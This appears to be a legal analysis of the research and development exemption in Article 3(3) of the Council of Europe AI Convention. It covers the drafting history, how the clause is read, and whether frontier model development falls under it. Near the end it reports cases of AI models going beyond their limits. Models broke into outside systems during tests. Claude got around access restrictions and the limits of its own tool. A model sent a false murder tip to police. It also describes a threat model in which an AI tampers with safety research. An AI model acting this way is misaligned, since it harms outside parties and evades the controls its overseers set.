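# The research and development exemption in the Council of Europe AI Convention

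## The treaty and how its research exemption was negotiated

Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence exempts research and development on AI systems that have not been made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty's full title is "Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", or the Convention for short. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and the first signatories signed it in Vilnius on 5 September.

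The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, with a mandate for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It works largely through treaties, such as the well-known European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which bind the states that join them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the AI Convention on this point with the EU's AI Act, which puts duties directly on the companies and public bodies that build or use AI systems. Only a Party, meaning a state (or the European Union) that has agreed to be bound, can break the AI Convention. The treaty affects companies only through the laws or policies their governments use to carry it out.

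Because the treaty is a framework convention, its obligations are looser still. An ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete obligations and gives rights to people or companies, whereas a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in applying them. According to Stoyanova, the committee that studied the options in 2020 saw some advantages in the looser form: detailed duties for AI might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might hinder innovation.

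### Who has to do what

Under Article 3(1) of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), a Party's duty depends on who is acting. Each Party must apply the Convention to what its public authorities do, and to what private actors do on their behalf, throughout an AI system's lifecycle, from design to retirement, including data collection, model building and testing. The duty is softer for other private actors: each Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose, and must file a declaration on how it intends to do so. It can either apply the treaty's main chapters (II to VI) to these actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend the declaration at any time. Parties therefore have a lot of discretion. The Explanatory Report, the treaty's official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024), describes the duty as binding but adds that a Party need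 not pass new legislation and may rely on administrative or even voluntary measures.

Norway has declared that it will apply the main chapters to private actors in full, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union will apply the chapters through its AI Act to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. That list does not include development, so the EU declaration sets a limit for private laboratories that is rather close to the one in Article 3(3).

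The Convention has two other exclusions besides the research exemption. Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether, in wording the drafters took from the Council of Europe's Statute. Both exclusions apply whether or not a system is still in development.

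The Convention does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. According to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch Treaty Database, the Dutch government's treaty register, 20 states and the European Union had signed by October 2026, but only the Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the Union is not a Council of Europe member state. No EU country has signed in its own name. The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, but has not ratified, and the register contains no declaration from it on private actors.

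### Two drafts without an exemption

The member states negotiated the treaty in the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), together with the European Union and eleven observer states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Committee of Ministers had asked CAI for a binding instrument that would also be "conducive to innovation". That instruction is the closest thing to a documented motive for regulating research lightly, but it does not mention an exemption, and CAI's first two drafts did not contain one.

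CAI's Chair put forward the first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022), on 30 June 2022. Under Article 4, the treaty would have covered the design, development and application of AI systems throughout their lifecycle, by public and private actors, with national defence as the only exclusion. Article 5 explicitly included research in two of its principles. Parties were to ensure that "any research, design, development and application" of AI was compatible with the core values of democratic societies and did not aim at undermining rights, democracy or the rule of law. They were also to ground the same four activities in sustainability, solidarity and the protection of the environment. From the third paragraph on, where the more demanding duties on equality, privacy, liability and safety began, the list omitted "research"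 and started with design. Research as such was therefore subject only to the lighter duties, while development was subject to all of them. This distinction matters for comparison with the later exemption, which covers both research and development.

The zero draft was a restricted document. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* made it public, along with the comments that governments, companies and civil society groups had sent in. (Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, also wrote that the draft applied only to AI in the public sector. Article 4 contradicts this, and so does the ICC's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce, which sat in CAI for industry.)

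In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sweden asked why Article 5(2) included research when Article 5(3) and the remaining paragraphs did not, and noted that the draft commentary explained the inclusion of research only for Article 5(1). Japan found the whole scope "unclear and too broad" and doubted whether anyone could sharply separate defence systems from other systems at the design and development stage, because AI so easily serves both purposes. ALLAI, a civil society group, welcomed the wide scope because it had fewer exceptions than the European Commission's proposed AI Act. Türkiye wanted the lifecycle to include the collection and labelling of data, since bias can enter a system at that stage.

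Large developers such as Microsoft had the most to gain from an exemption, but Microsoft did not ask CAI to leave research out. It supported the draft's broad direction, complained that the draft hardly mentioned testing, and urged CAI to endorse continuous testing, including tests by developers while a system is still in development. Sweden's question and Japan's complaint put some pressure on the scope, but neither was a request for a research exemption, and they are too little to trace the later clause to them.

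The Chair's next draft, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dates from 6 January 2023. It again excluded only national defence. The word "research" no longer appeared in the principles, only in an article on "safe innovation", under which Parties would provide supervised environments for testing AI systems, with a view to encouraging research. The scope rule also moved towards use, applying the treaty to systems "used in a context involving issues" of human rights, democracy or the rule of law, throughout their lifecycle. Although the draft contained no explicit research exemption, one could already argue that an experimental system never used in such a context fell outside the treaty.

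### The Chair's proposal of July 2023

The exemption first appears in Article 4(2) of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2023). The article would exclude research and development on AI systems from the treaty "unless the systems are tested or otherwise used in ways" that could interfere with human rights and fundamental freedoms, democracy or the rule of law.

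The article is marked with an asterisk, which in this draft means that the Chair had drafted the provision with the help of CAI's Secretariat and the committee had not yet discussed it. Nearly every article before the final clauses has the same mark, so it is not evidence that the exemption was handled unusually. It does show that the exemption entered the text as the Chair's proposal, before any state had agreed to it in committee. The draft contains no indication of whether a delegation had asked the Chair for it.

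Article 4(1) covered AI systems with the potential to interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. For research and development, Article 4(2) would have made coverage depend on what researchers did with a system rather than on what it could do. For example, a tool for identifying faces in crowds has the potential to interfere with privacy, so Article 4(1) alone would cover a laboratory's work to design and develop it. Under Article 4(2), that work would stay outside the treaty until someone tested or otherwise used the tool in a way that put people's rights at stake.

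The July clause had no end point either, so it covered research and development on any AI system, including one that had been on the market for years.

The same draft took the opposite approach to testing. Its Article 12 would have required each Party to provide a controlled environment, supervised by its authorities, for testing AI systems "for research and innovation", so that the tests did no harm. The Chair thus seems to have intended a trade in which research was exempt from the general duties but testing was officially supervised, though this is an inference from reading the two articles together. By December 2023 the testing duty had been weakened to encouragement, with several alternative verbs still in square brackets.

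### Three options and an alternative

The scope article was still unsettled after CAI's second reading. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), which records the outcome on 18 December 2023, contains three complete versions of the article and a separate alternative on research.

Option A kept the July exemption almost word for word.

Option B would have exempted research unless the systems "are designed, developed, used or decommissioned" in ways that could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because research and development consists of designing and developing systems, this condition brought back nearly everything the Convention would have covered without an exemption. The work that remained exempt was mostly harmless and mostly out of scope anyway. The negotiators had not agreed on the wording of Option B. The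 draft also had "tested or otherwise used in" in brackets as an alternative to the quoted phrase, and the words "and development" were in brackets too, which left open whether the clause would exempt research alone.

The alternative appeared below Option B, also in brackets. It provided that where work on AI systems involved research, "such research shall be within the scope" of the Convention.

Option C contained no exemption, so research would have stayed within the treaty's scope. Under it, nothing in the Convention would "prevent research and development activities" that complied with a Party's domestic law, without prejudice to the general scope rule. This offered little reassurance, because a Party would be changing its domestic law to carry out the Convention, and research would then have to comply with the changed law.

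In December 2023, the drafts under discussion ranged from a broad exemption for research and development to its express inclusion, which casts doubt on any account that treats the exemption as settled from the summer onwards.

The options also tied research to a much bigger dispute over how far the treaty should cover private companies. They shared a heading on "public/private and research activities", and each combined a research clause with a rule for private actors. Option A treated public and private actors alike. Option B bound public authorities and asked Parties only to take "appropriate steps" for private entities. Option C covered everyone in principle but had Parties deal with private actors "progressively". A delegation that cared mainly about companies therefore had to choose a research clause as well. This may partly explain why there is so little record of the exemption as a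 separate subject.

### What the final text changed

CAI completed its third and last reading in March 2024, when it adopted its final draft. The Committee of Ministers then approved the draft. The Convention combines parts of different packages. For private actors, it uses the two-tier structure of Option B, with language about addressing "risks and impacts" that resembles a passage in Option C. For research, it uses the basic structure of Option A with three changes.

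The final wording of Article 3(3) narrows the exemption to systems "not yet made available for use". Under the July wording, a company that had released a model and kept developing it could have claimed the exemption for the later work, but the final wording ends the exemption for a system once it is released. The Chair had used a similar phrase in July, in a proposed article on risk management under which Parties might require testing before a system was "made available for first use".

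The testing exception also became narrower, which favours developers. The July draft brought research back into scope if systems "are tested or otherwise used" in ways that could interfere with rights, while the Convention does so only for "testing or similar activities". The words "otherwise used" would have covered any use that could interfere with rights. Suppose a developer runs an unreleased model on its own job applicants and rejects some of them based on its output. Under the July draft, the treaty would apply because this use could interfere with the applicants' rights. Under the final text, anyone claiming that the treaty applies would have to argue that screening applicants is similar to testing, or that the developer has already made the system available by using it this way.

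The third change is the opening proviso, which makes the exemption without prejudice to Article 13, on safe innovation, and Article 25(2), under which Parties exchange information about AI's risks and benefits. The Explanatory Report specifies that this exchange includes effects arising in research contexts. Both articles therefore apply to research that is otherwise exempt, though they require little of Parties.

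The final exemption is narrower than the Chair's original for models already on the market, since the Convention covers research on them that the July draft would have left out. It is wider for unreleased models, because a developer can use them in many ways that are neither testing nor similar to it. This second change matters more for a company that makes heavy use of its own models before releasing them.

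### Who wanted it

The published documents do not show which governments wanted the exemption or who proposed the changes of early 2024. CAI worked partly in ten plenary sessions and partly in a drafting group that met in private. By the Council of Europe's count, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part in the negotiations as observers, but they had no seat in the drafting group.

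The United States reportedly asked for this arrangement. Statewatch, relying on the news outlet Euractiv and its anonymous sources, says the aim was "to avoid countries' positions becoming public", and adds that the secretariat entered the American proposal in the minutes as if CAI had decided on it. This account is second-hand and concerns the format of the meetings, so it is not evidence that the United States sought the research exemption. CAI's Chair, Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality in early 2023 by arguing that delegates in international negotiations need to be able to take positions without being quoted in public.

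In June 2023 CAI told its Secretariat to organise informal meetings of the drafting group, to run until December, on outstanding issues. The exemption appeared a month after that instruction, and the competing options came out at the end of the meeting period. The choice among them was made in the three months after 18 December. This timing fits the report by the rapporteur of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that the compromises on scope came at the last stage.

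Stoyanova wrote to CAI's Secretariat for more information. It replied on 1 April 2025 that the preparatory works, "including the positions of different states, are not publicly accessible". She points out that the Council of Europe normally makes treaties this way. In 1965 its Parliamentary Assembly recommended that the preparatory works of conventions be public, and the Committee of Ministers refused. The Committee offered explanatory reports instead, on condition that they did not reveal the attitudes of the governments' experts.

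The Explanatory Report to the Convention reflects that bargain. Its paragraph on Article 3(3) confirms that the drafters intended to exempt research and development under certain conditions, but does not explain why. By its own terms, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, though it may help readers understand it. Stoyanova would treat it either as part of the context for reading the treaty's words or as a supplementary means of interpretation under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out general rules for interpreting treaties. She counts the published drafts as supplementary means as well. A court or government unsure how far "testing or similar activities" extends could therefore consult the drafts and take into account that the words "otherwise used" appeared there and the negotiators did not keep them.

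## What Article 3(3) exempts and what it leaves in scope

Article 3(3) is a single sentence. In the treaty text that the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce, the Convention "shall not apply to research and development activities" on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless "testing or similar activities" take place in a way that has "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. To find out whether a particular piece of work is exempt, one has to answer up to four questions:

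1. Is the activity research and development? If not, the exemption does not apply.
2. Has anyone made the system available for use? If so, the exemption does not apply.
3. Is the activity testing, or something similar? If not, it is exempt.
4. Could it, in the way the researchers go about it, interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law? If so, the Convention applies. If not, the activity is exempt.

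Short summaries of the clause tend to omit one of these conditions. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, writes that the treaty will not apply to research and development except when testing may interfere with rights. Although Rotenberg took part in the drafting, this summary omits the condition that the system has not yet been made available for use. It therefore fits the July 2023 draft, which set no end point for the exemption, better than the final text.

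### Is it research and development?

The Convention defines an AI system but not research or development. The closest thing to a definition is a list of lifecycle stages in paragraph 15 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report: planning and design, data collection and processing, development (including model building and fine-tuning), testing, supply, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The drafters deliberately left the list open. The stages up to and including testing fit the ordinary meaning of research and development and normally come before release.

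The clause covers companies and commercial work as well as universities. Although paragraph 33's reference to professional standards for "scientific research" might suggest an academic exemption, the treaty's text also includes development, which is what companies call most of their product work. A start-up building a hiring tool to sell is therefore doing exempt work, at least until it starts testing.

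The research also has to be "regarding" the unreleased system. A sociologist who uses a commercial chatbot to sort interview transcripts is doing research, but the exemption does not apply because the chatbot is already on the market. The case of chemists who use an unreleased in-house model to pick drug candidates is less clear. Their research is about drugs rather than the model, so on a strict reading the exemption does not cover it.

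### Has anyone made the system available?

The Convention does not define "made available for use" either. The phrase could mean a public launch, delivery to one customer, or access for the developer's own staff. The Explanatory Report lists "supply/making the systems available for use" as a separate stage from deployment. A system can therefore become available before it is deployed, and a developer does not keep the exemption merely because buyers have not started using the product. It remains unclear whether the recipient must be outside the developer's organisation, which is an important question for companies that use their own models before releasing them.

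The words "not yet" suggest that a system cannot regain the exemption once it has lost it. Nothing in the text restores the exemption if a company withdraws a faulty product for further research.

The clause refers to systems, and developers often build a new system on an existing model. The Explanatory Report counts fine-tuning an existing model as development, so a firm that adapts a released language model to sort asylum applications is probably developing a new system. Its work would then be exempt until it releases that system or tests it in a risky way.

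Parties could eventually settle some of these points through the Conference of the Parties, a body of their representatives set up by Article 23, which can suggest interpretations of the treaty's terms. Its recommendations will not be binding, but according to the Explanatory Report, Parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. The Conference cannot start work until the Convention enters into force.

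### Is it testing or something similar?

Verification and validation are fairly clearly "similar" to testing, since the Explanatory Report puts them in the same lifecycle stage. Other activities could resemble testing in their purpose, which is to find out how a system behaves, or in their effect, which may be to expose people to an unproven system. A pilot scheme resembles testing in both respects, as does "live experimentation", which the report's commentary on Article 13 lists next to development, training and testing.

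Data collection is the difficult case, as when a developer copies millions of private messages to train a model that predicts loan defaults. The copying may intrude on privacy more than any later test of the model. Someone who wants the treaty to cover it can argue that an activity is similar to testing if it puts people at a comparable risk, and can cite Article 1, under which all activities within the lifecycle should be fully consistent with human rights.

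The case against is stronger. The drafters listed data collection, model building and testing as separate stages, and their commentary on Article 13 names training separately from testing. Yet Article 3(3) mentions only testing. The drafters also considered, but did not adopt, an earlier option that would have brought risky design and development back into scope.

Article 3(1) already limits the treaty to activities within the lifecycle of AI systems "that have the potential to interfere" with rights, democracy and the rule of law. Grammatically, the quoted phrase could describe either the activities or the systems.

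If the treaty covers only activities that could themselves interfere with rights, harmless research is already outside it, and the exemption matters only for research that could interfere with rights. The exemption would have no effect if all such research counted as "similar" to testing, so on this reading "similar" must mean more than equally risky.

If coverage depends on whether the system is risky, as paragraph 25 of the Explanatory Report suggests, the treaty covers all work on a risky system, including the harmless parts. Even if "similar" is read broadly, the exemption would then still remove those harmless parts from scope. But the benefit would be small, because Article 1(2) already lets Parties adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm, and harmless work would attract few duties even without the exemption.

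On either reading, the exemption matters most for work that is risky but is not testing, which in AI development mainly means collecting data and training models on it. Data collection is therefore probably not a "similar" activity. The exception for testing and similar activities might still apply where data collection is hard to separate from testing, for example when a developer lets members of the public use an unfinished chatbot and records their conversations as training data.

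### Could the testing interfere with rights?

Whether a test is in scope depends on how the developer conducts it. A company could test the same lie detector on informed, paid volunteers or on travellers at a border whose results affect whether they get in, but only the second test clearly has the potential to interfere with rights. The European Commission (2025), in its proposal that the EU join the treaty, describes the exception as covering testing that has "the potential to interfere", but omits the words about how the testing is conducted. This makes it easier to wrongly assume that any test of a risky system is in scope.

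The threshold for bringing testing into scope looks low, because the potential for interference is enough. Someone therefore has to assess the test before it starts, and a test that turned out to be harmless may still have been in scope. Article 3(3) also does not say that the interference must be significant, unlike Articles 14 and 15, on remedies and procedural safeguards, which apply only where a system significantly affects human rights. The drafters explained that they meant "significantly" as a threshold in those articles.

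An interference also need not be a violation. Stoyanova notes, in discussing the EU's AI Act, that an intrusion on private life does not violate human rights law if it is proportionate. A test that would intrude on someone's privacy for good and lawful reasons can therefore still fall under the testing exception.

It is unclear how likely the interference has to be. Stoyanova finds the treaty's vocabulary confused because it uses "risks", "adverse impacts" and "potential to interfere" without explaining how they relate, though she thinks potential is close to risk. Switzerland's federal office of justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) describes the condition in two ways in its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). The main text makes it a condition of the exemption that tests do not impair rights, while the summary, which is closer to the treaty,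 makes it a condition that they could not.

A test should fall within scope if it threatens any one of human rights, democracy or the rule of law, even though Article 3(3) joins them with "and". Hardly any test would threaten all three, and paragraph 25 of the Explanatory Report uses "or" in the corresponding phrase.

It is unclear whether a risky test brings only itself or the whole research project back into scope. Under paragraph 33, research and development is exempt on condition that the testing poses no potential for interference, and the Bundesamt für Justiz also treats harmless testing as a precondition for the exemption. Taken literally, this condition means that one risky test would end the exemption for the whole project, including the training that came before it. Most readers will assume that only the test comes back into scope. That reading is more practical, because researchers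 can tell the status of each activity while they are doing it, but the wording does not clearly support it.

### What still applies to exempt research

The opening words of Article 3(3), "without prejudice to", keep Articles 13 and 25(2) in force for exempt research. Under Article 13, each Party "is called upon to enable, as appropriate," controlled environments for developing, experimenting with and testing AI systems under official supervision. Exempting research from this article would make little sense, since these environments are meant for unreleased systems. The Explanatory Report gives regulatory sandboxes as an example. In a sandbox, a developer tries out a system under a regulator's supervision, often with temporary relief from some rules. The Explanatory Report also lists special guidance and no-action letters, in which a regulator explains in advance how it will treat a novel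 project.

Article 13 calls on governments to make sandboxes possible, but does not oblige any developer to enter one. Some governments already have comparable arrangements. According to the Bundesamt für Justiz's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a set of factsheets for a workshop on implementing the treaty, Swiss law allows special permits for testing automated vehicles, as well as pilot projects in several other fields. Sandboxes in the strict sense, where regulators correct breaches without punishing them, are less developed in Switzerland.

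Article 25(2) is worded more firmly. Under the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), which already contained the final wording of Article 3(3), Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information", including on risks "that have arisen in research contexts". If a laboratory in one country finds that an experimental system can manipulate voters, its government should consider telling the others. But the duty is between governments, and the article does not require laboratories to report anything, so a government can share only what it has learned in some other way.

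Exempt research remains subject to other law. According to paragraph 33 of the Explanatory Report, it should comply with applicable human rights and domestic law, and with recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research. The paragraph adds no new duty, but it makes clear that Article 3(3) does not permit anyone to ignore data protection law or an ethics committee. Article 21 also preserves existing human rights obligations, and Article 22 allows a Party to give people wider protection than the treaty requires, for example by regulating the research that the treaty exempts.

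### How release reaches back to earlier work

Exempt work can later become relevant under the Convention. According to paragraph 34 of the Explanatory Report, systems that developers release as a result of exempt research "would need in principle to comply" with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". The treaty does not state this, and the report is not authoritative. But the idea fits the treaty's text, because Article 3(3) no longer exempts a system once it is available, and Article 3(1) covers activities throughout its lifecycle.

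It is not obvious how this can work, since nobody can go back and follow a rule that did not apply at the time. The most sensible reading is that a Party has to ensure that the released system meets the treaty's standards, including those that depend on how the developer built it.

How well this works depends on the standard. Article 10 requires measures for equality and non-discrimination, and the Explanatory Report identifies unrepresentative training data as one source of bias. A developer who finds such bias shortly before release can collect better data and retrain the model. Transparency under Article 8 is harder to achieve late. It can involve recording where data came from and how the developer trained the system, and records that nobody kept may be impossible to reconstruct. If the developer intruded on people's privacy when collecting the data, deleting it does not undo the intrusion,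 and only the law that applied at the time can provide a remedy.

In practice, the delayed effect mostly influences developers before release. A developer who intends to release a system has reason to keep records and check the data from the start, although the Convention does not yet require it. A developer who never releases the system has no such reason and may never have to meet the Convention's standards for its training.

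The words "in principle" imply exceptions, but the report gives none. The Bundesamt für Justiz has become firmer on this point. It wrote in its 2024 analysis that released systems *should* generally be compatible with the Convention, including in their design and development, and in its 2025 factsheets that they generally *must* comply. Workshop material is weak evidence of a government's legal position, but it shows how one likely Party reads paragraph 34.

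The same approach helps with an apparent contradiction in Article 16, on risk management. Under Article 16(2)(g), Parties must require, where appropriate, testing of AI systems "before making them available for first use". This testing takes place before release, when the Convention supposedly does not apply.

It is better to treat the testing required by Article 16 as a condition of release than to argue that this specific rule overrides the general exemption. Article 3(3) lists the articles it leaves untouched, and Article 16 is not among them. Making a system available is not research, so a Party can forbid it until the developer has done adequate tests. A developer who does not want to test can keep the system in the laboratory. If the required test could itself interfere with rights, the testing exception brings it into scope directly.

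Article 16(2)(d) requires iterative risk management throughout the lifecycle, and the Explanatory Report describes an assessment at the beginning of the lifecycle as a critical first step. A developer can still complete a test just before release, but by then it is too late for an assessment at the beginning. For exempt work, a Party can probably require only that the developer has assessed the risks properly by the time of release.

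### Example: a hospital's triage model

Suppose a public hospital builds a model that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need care. Because the hospital is a public authority, the Convention applies to this work in full unless an exemption covers it.

The hospital's staff start by designing the model, which is an exempt activity. They have to decide what counts as urgent, and a bad choice could disadvantage some patients later. For example, if they train the model to predict how much treatment patients received in the past, it may underrate the needs of groups who received too little. The Convention does not require the staff to address this risk until they release the model.

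Next they train the model on patient records, which affects privacy because the records contain some of the most sensitive information about a person. Training is exempt too unless it counts as similar to testing, which is unlikely. Medical confidentiality and data protection law still apply.

The staff then try the model on old cases, comparing its rankings with what happened to the patients. This is testing, so the fourth question arises for the first time. The trial cannot change anyone's treatment, but it uses patient records. The potential for interference is small if the records stay inside the hospital and contain no names, but the trial is probably in scope if the hospital sends identifiable records to an outside contractor.

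Developers usually set aside some records for testing and train on the rest. If the hospital handled both sets equally carelessly, the Convention would therefore cover what it did with the test records but not with the much larger training set, which is a strange result. One way to avoid this is to count only interference that comes from trying out the system, such as wrong or unfair decisions about people, and to leave data handling to privacy law. Another is to read paragraph 33 literally, so that the risky test would bring the training into scope as well. The text does not settle the matter.

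A trial on live patients is much easier to classify. If nurses act on the model's rankings, an error could delay urgent care, so the trial is in scope. The hospital has arguably also made the model available to its nurses, which would end the exemption altogether. If the model runs in the background and nobody sees its output until afterwards, the trial is more like the one on old cases.

The exemption ends when the hospital puts the model into regular use. The hospital then needs to be able to explain what data it used and show that the model does not discriminate, and it should have tested the model beforehand. If the early choice about what counts as urgent turns out to have biased the rankings, the hospital cannot defend itself by saying that the design work was exempt.

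A year later, the staff retrain the model on newer records. This retraining is most likely in scope, even though the first round of training, on the same kind of records, was exempt. Article 16(2)(g) requires testing both before first use and when systems "are significantly modified", which implies that a modified system is still the same system. The staff might argue that the retrained version is a new system that is not yet available, with some support from paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report, under which lifecycle activities may "start all over again" after substantial changes. The hospital would have a better claim to the exemption if it built a successor from scratch and kept it apart from the model in use.

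## Whether frontier model development falls outside the treaty

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer trains it, tests it and often uses it for the company's own work, which is called internal deployment, before releasing it. Article 3(3) could exempt most of this activity from the Convention, and the exemption might never end if the developer never releases the model.

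Some of the risks of frontier models arise in this period and do not depend on a release. A thief can copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, as soon as training has produced them. A model used inside a company can also do damage there. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the American developer Anthropic considers a model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

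Developers build some models they do not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), three Anthropic models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, and one was an internal research model "not intended for general release".

### Who has objected, and to what

Few published objections to Article 3(3) exist, and they are not about frontier models. The most detailed is Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* of 11 April 2024, about a month before the treaty's adoption. Amnesty asked both bodies to reject "blanket exemptions" for national security, defence, and research and development. It argued that leaving out research risks allowing technologies that violate rights by design, and that governments or companies could deploy harmful systems "under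 the guise of testing". It acknowledged that the draft brought risky testing back into scope, but complained that nobody had explained how to assess the potential for interference.

Amnesty's main example was border control, where a UN Special Rapporteur had found in 2020 that governments and others were trying out new technologies on migrants and refugees. Its worry about disguised deployment seems weaker than its worry about design. A government that tries an unfinished system on asylum seekers is running a test that could obviously interfere with their rights, so the testing exception brings it under the treaty, but that exception does not extend to design.

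After the treaty opened for signature, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, made much the same objection in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024). They argue that the clause rules out any "initial control" of whether a technology complies with human rights, and they urge Parties to apply the Convention to research as far as possible anyway, which Article 22 allows. Their objection is right about models that never leave the laboratory, but it goes too far for models that developers later release, since a Party can require tests before release and judge the design afterwards.

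The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, did not take up the point. The rapporteur's report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), listed Amnesty's demand on research but proposed no change to Article 3(3). The Assembly's adopted opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), proposed eleven amendments, including a narrower exclusion for national security and defence, but none to the research clause.

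This is not good evidence that the Assembly approved of the exemption. Ævarsdóttir tended to agree with most of the critics on scope, but she limited her amendments to points she considered important enough and reasonable given the treaty's overall structure. She received Amnesty's submission five days before her report appeared. She had also supported Option A of the December 2023 draft, which contained a research exemption, but she said she did so because that option covered private companies.

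Most other critics also focused on companies and security. AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter Council of Europe AI Convention* (2024), an appeal from civil society groups and academics, demanded equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. Of the critics Ævarsdóttir summarises, only Amnesty mentions research and development. Among the rest, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights came closest, asking that *any* exemption be necessary and proportionate.

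No scholar, campaign group or AI safety organisation seems to have argued in print that Article 3(3) leaves frontier models out of the treaty, or that it does not, so either case has to start from the treaty's text. The drafters knew about the wider debate on frontier AI. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists the Bletchley Declaration, from the November 2023 summit on AI safety, and a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems among the texts that inspired the negotiations. CAI settled the final wording of the exemption some months after both texts came out.

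### How far the replies go

A defender of the clause could say that the drafters never meant the Convention to be a general AI safety law. Under paragraph 12 of the Explanatory Report, the Convention "does not intend to regulate" every aspect of the lifecycle, "nor artificial intelligence technologies as such". On this view, protecting model weights is a matter for security law, and the exemption creates no gap because the treaty would not have covered their theft anyway.

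This is partly right, since the theft of a company's software is not usually a human rights issue. But paragraph 12 also focuses the treaty on systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a model that can break into computer networks is such a system. If criminals could use stolen weights to shut down a hospital, the state's duty to protect its residents would be at stake. The closest provision is Article 12 on reliability, where Ævarsdóttir finds the principle of safety and security. Paragraph 12 therefore limits what a Party would have to demand of a laboratory but does not exclude frontier models from the treaty. The drafters also wanted to cover the whole lifecycle partly so that the Convention would apply to "not only current but future risks". A new model's dangerous abilities first appear during development, the part of the lifecycle that the exemption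 mostly removes.

The testing exception is of little use against the theft of model weights. Storing weights is not testing, and an intruder can copy them when no test is running. At most, a Party could look at security as part of a risky test, for example if a laboratory sent its weights to an outside evaluator.

Obligations that take effect only at release also give a laboratory little reason to guard a model's weights before then, because compliance at release cannot undo an earlier theft. It also cannot undo harm that the model has already done during internal use.

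### One model from pretraining to release

Suppose the Convention is in force, Norway has ratified it, and a private laboratory is building a frontier model there. Norway would apply the main chapters in full to private actors, so whether they cover the laboratory's development work depends largely on Article 3(3).

| Stage | Does the exemption apply? | How sure is that? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Fairly sure |
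| Evaluation in an isolated environment | Yes, if the isolation works | Fairly sure |
| Evaluation with live internet access | Usually not | Fairly sure |
| Use by staff for AI research | Possibly | Unsure, as the text supports two readings |
| Access for selected customers | No | Fairly sure |
| Public release | No | Certain |

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. It is development in the ordinary sense, not testing. The main complication arises when a laboratory trains on conversations that people had with its earlier chatbot. The Convention probably applies to how the laboratory collects and reuses those conversations, because that chatbot is already on the market.

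Evaluation in an isolated environment is testing, but a model that solves made-up problems on a closed network can hardly affect anyone's rights unless the isolation fails. It failed in the incidents that Axios describes. Anthropic's models were attempting "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice target, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected to the internet. After OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered the break-ins.

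Article 3(3) does not mention what the tester believed, so tests like these would probably be in scope even if everyone involved thought the network was closed. A laboratory that wants to rely on the exemption therefore needs to check that the network is closed before testing.

### Tests on the live internet

If the laboratory deliberately gives an unreleased model live internet access, the testing exception is much more likely to apply. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL shorteners to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state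 or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment from Anthropic to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the form as if it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam and not forwarded to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

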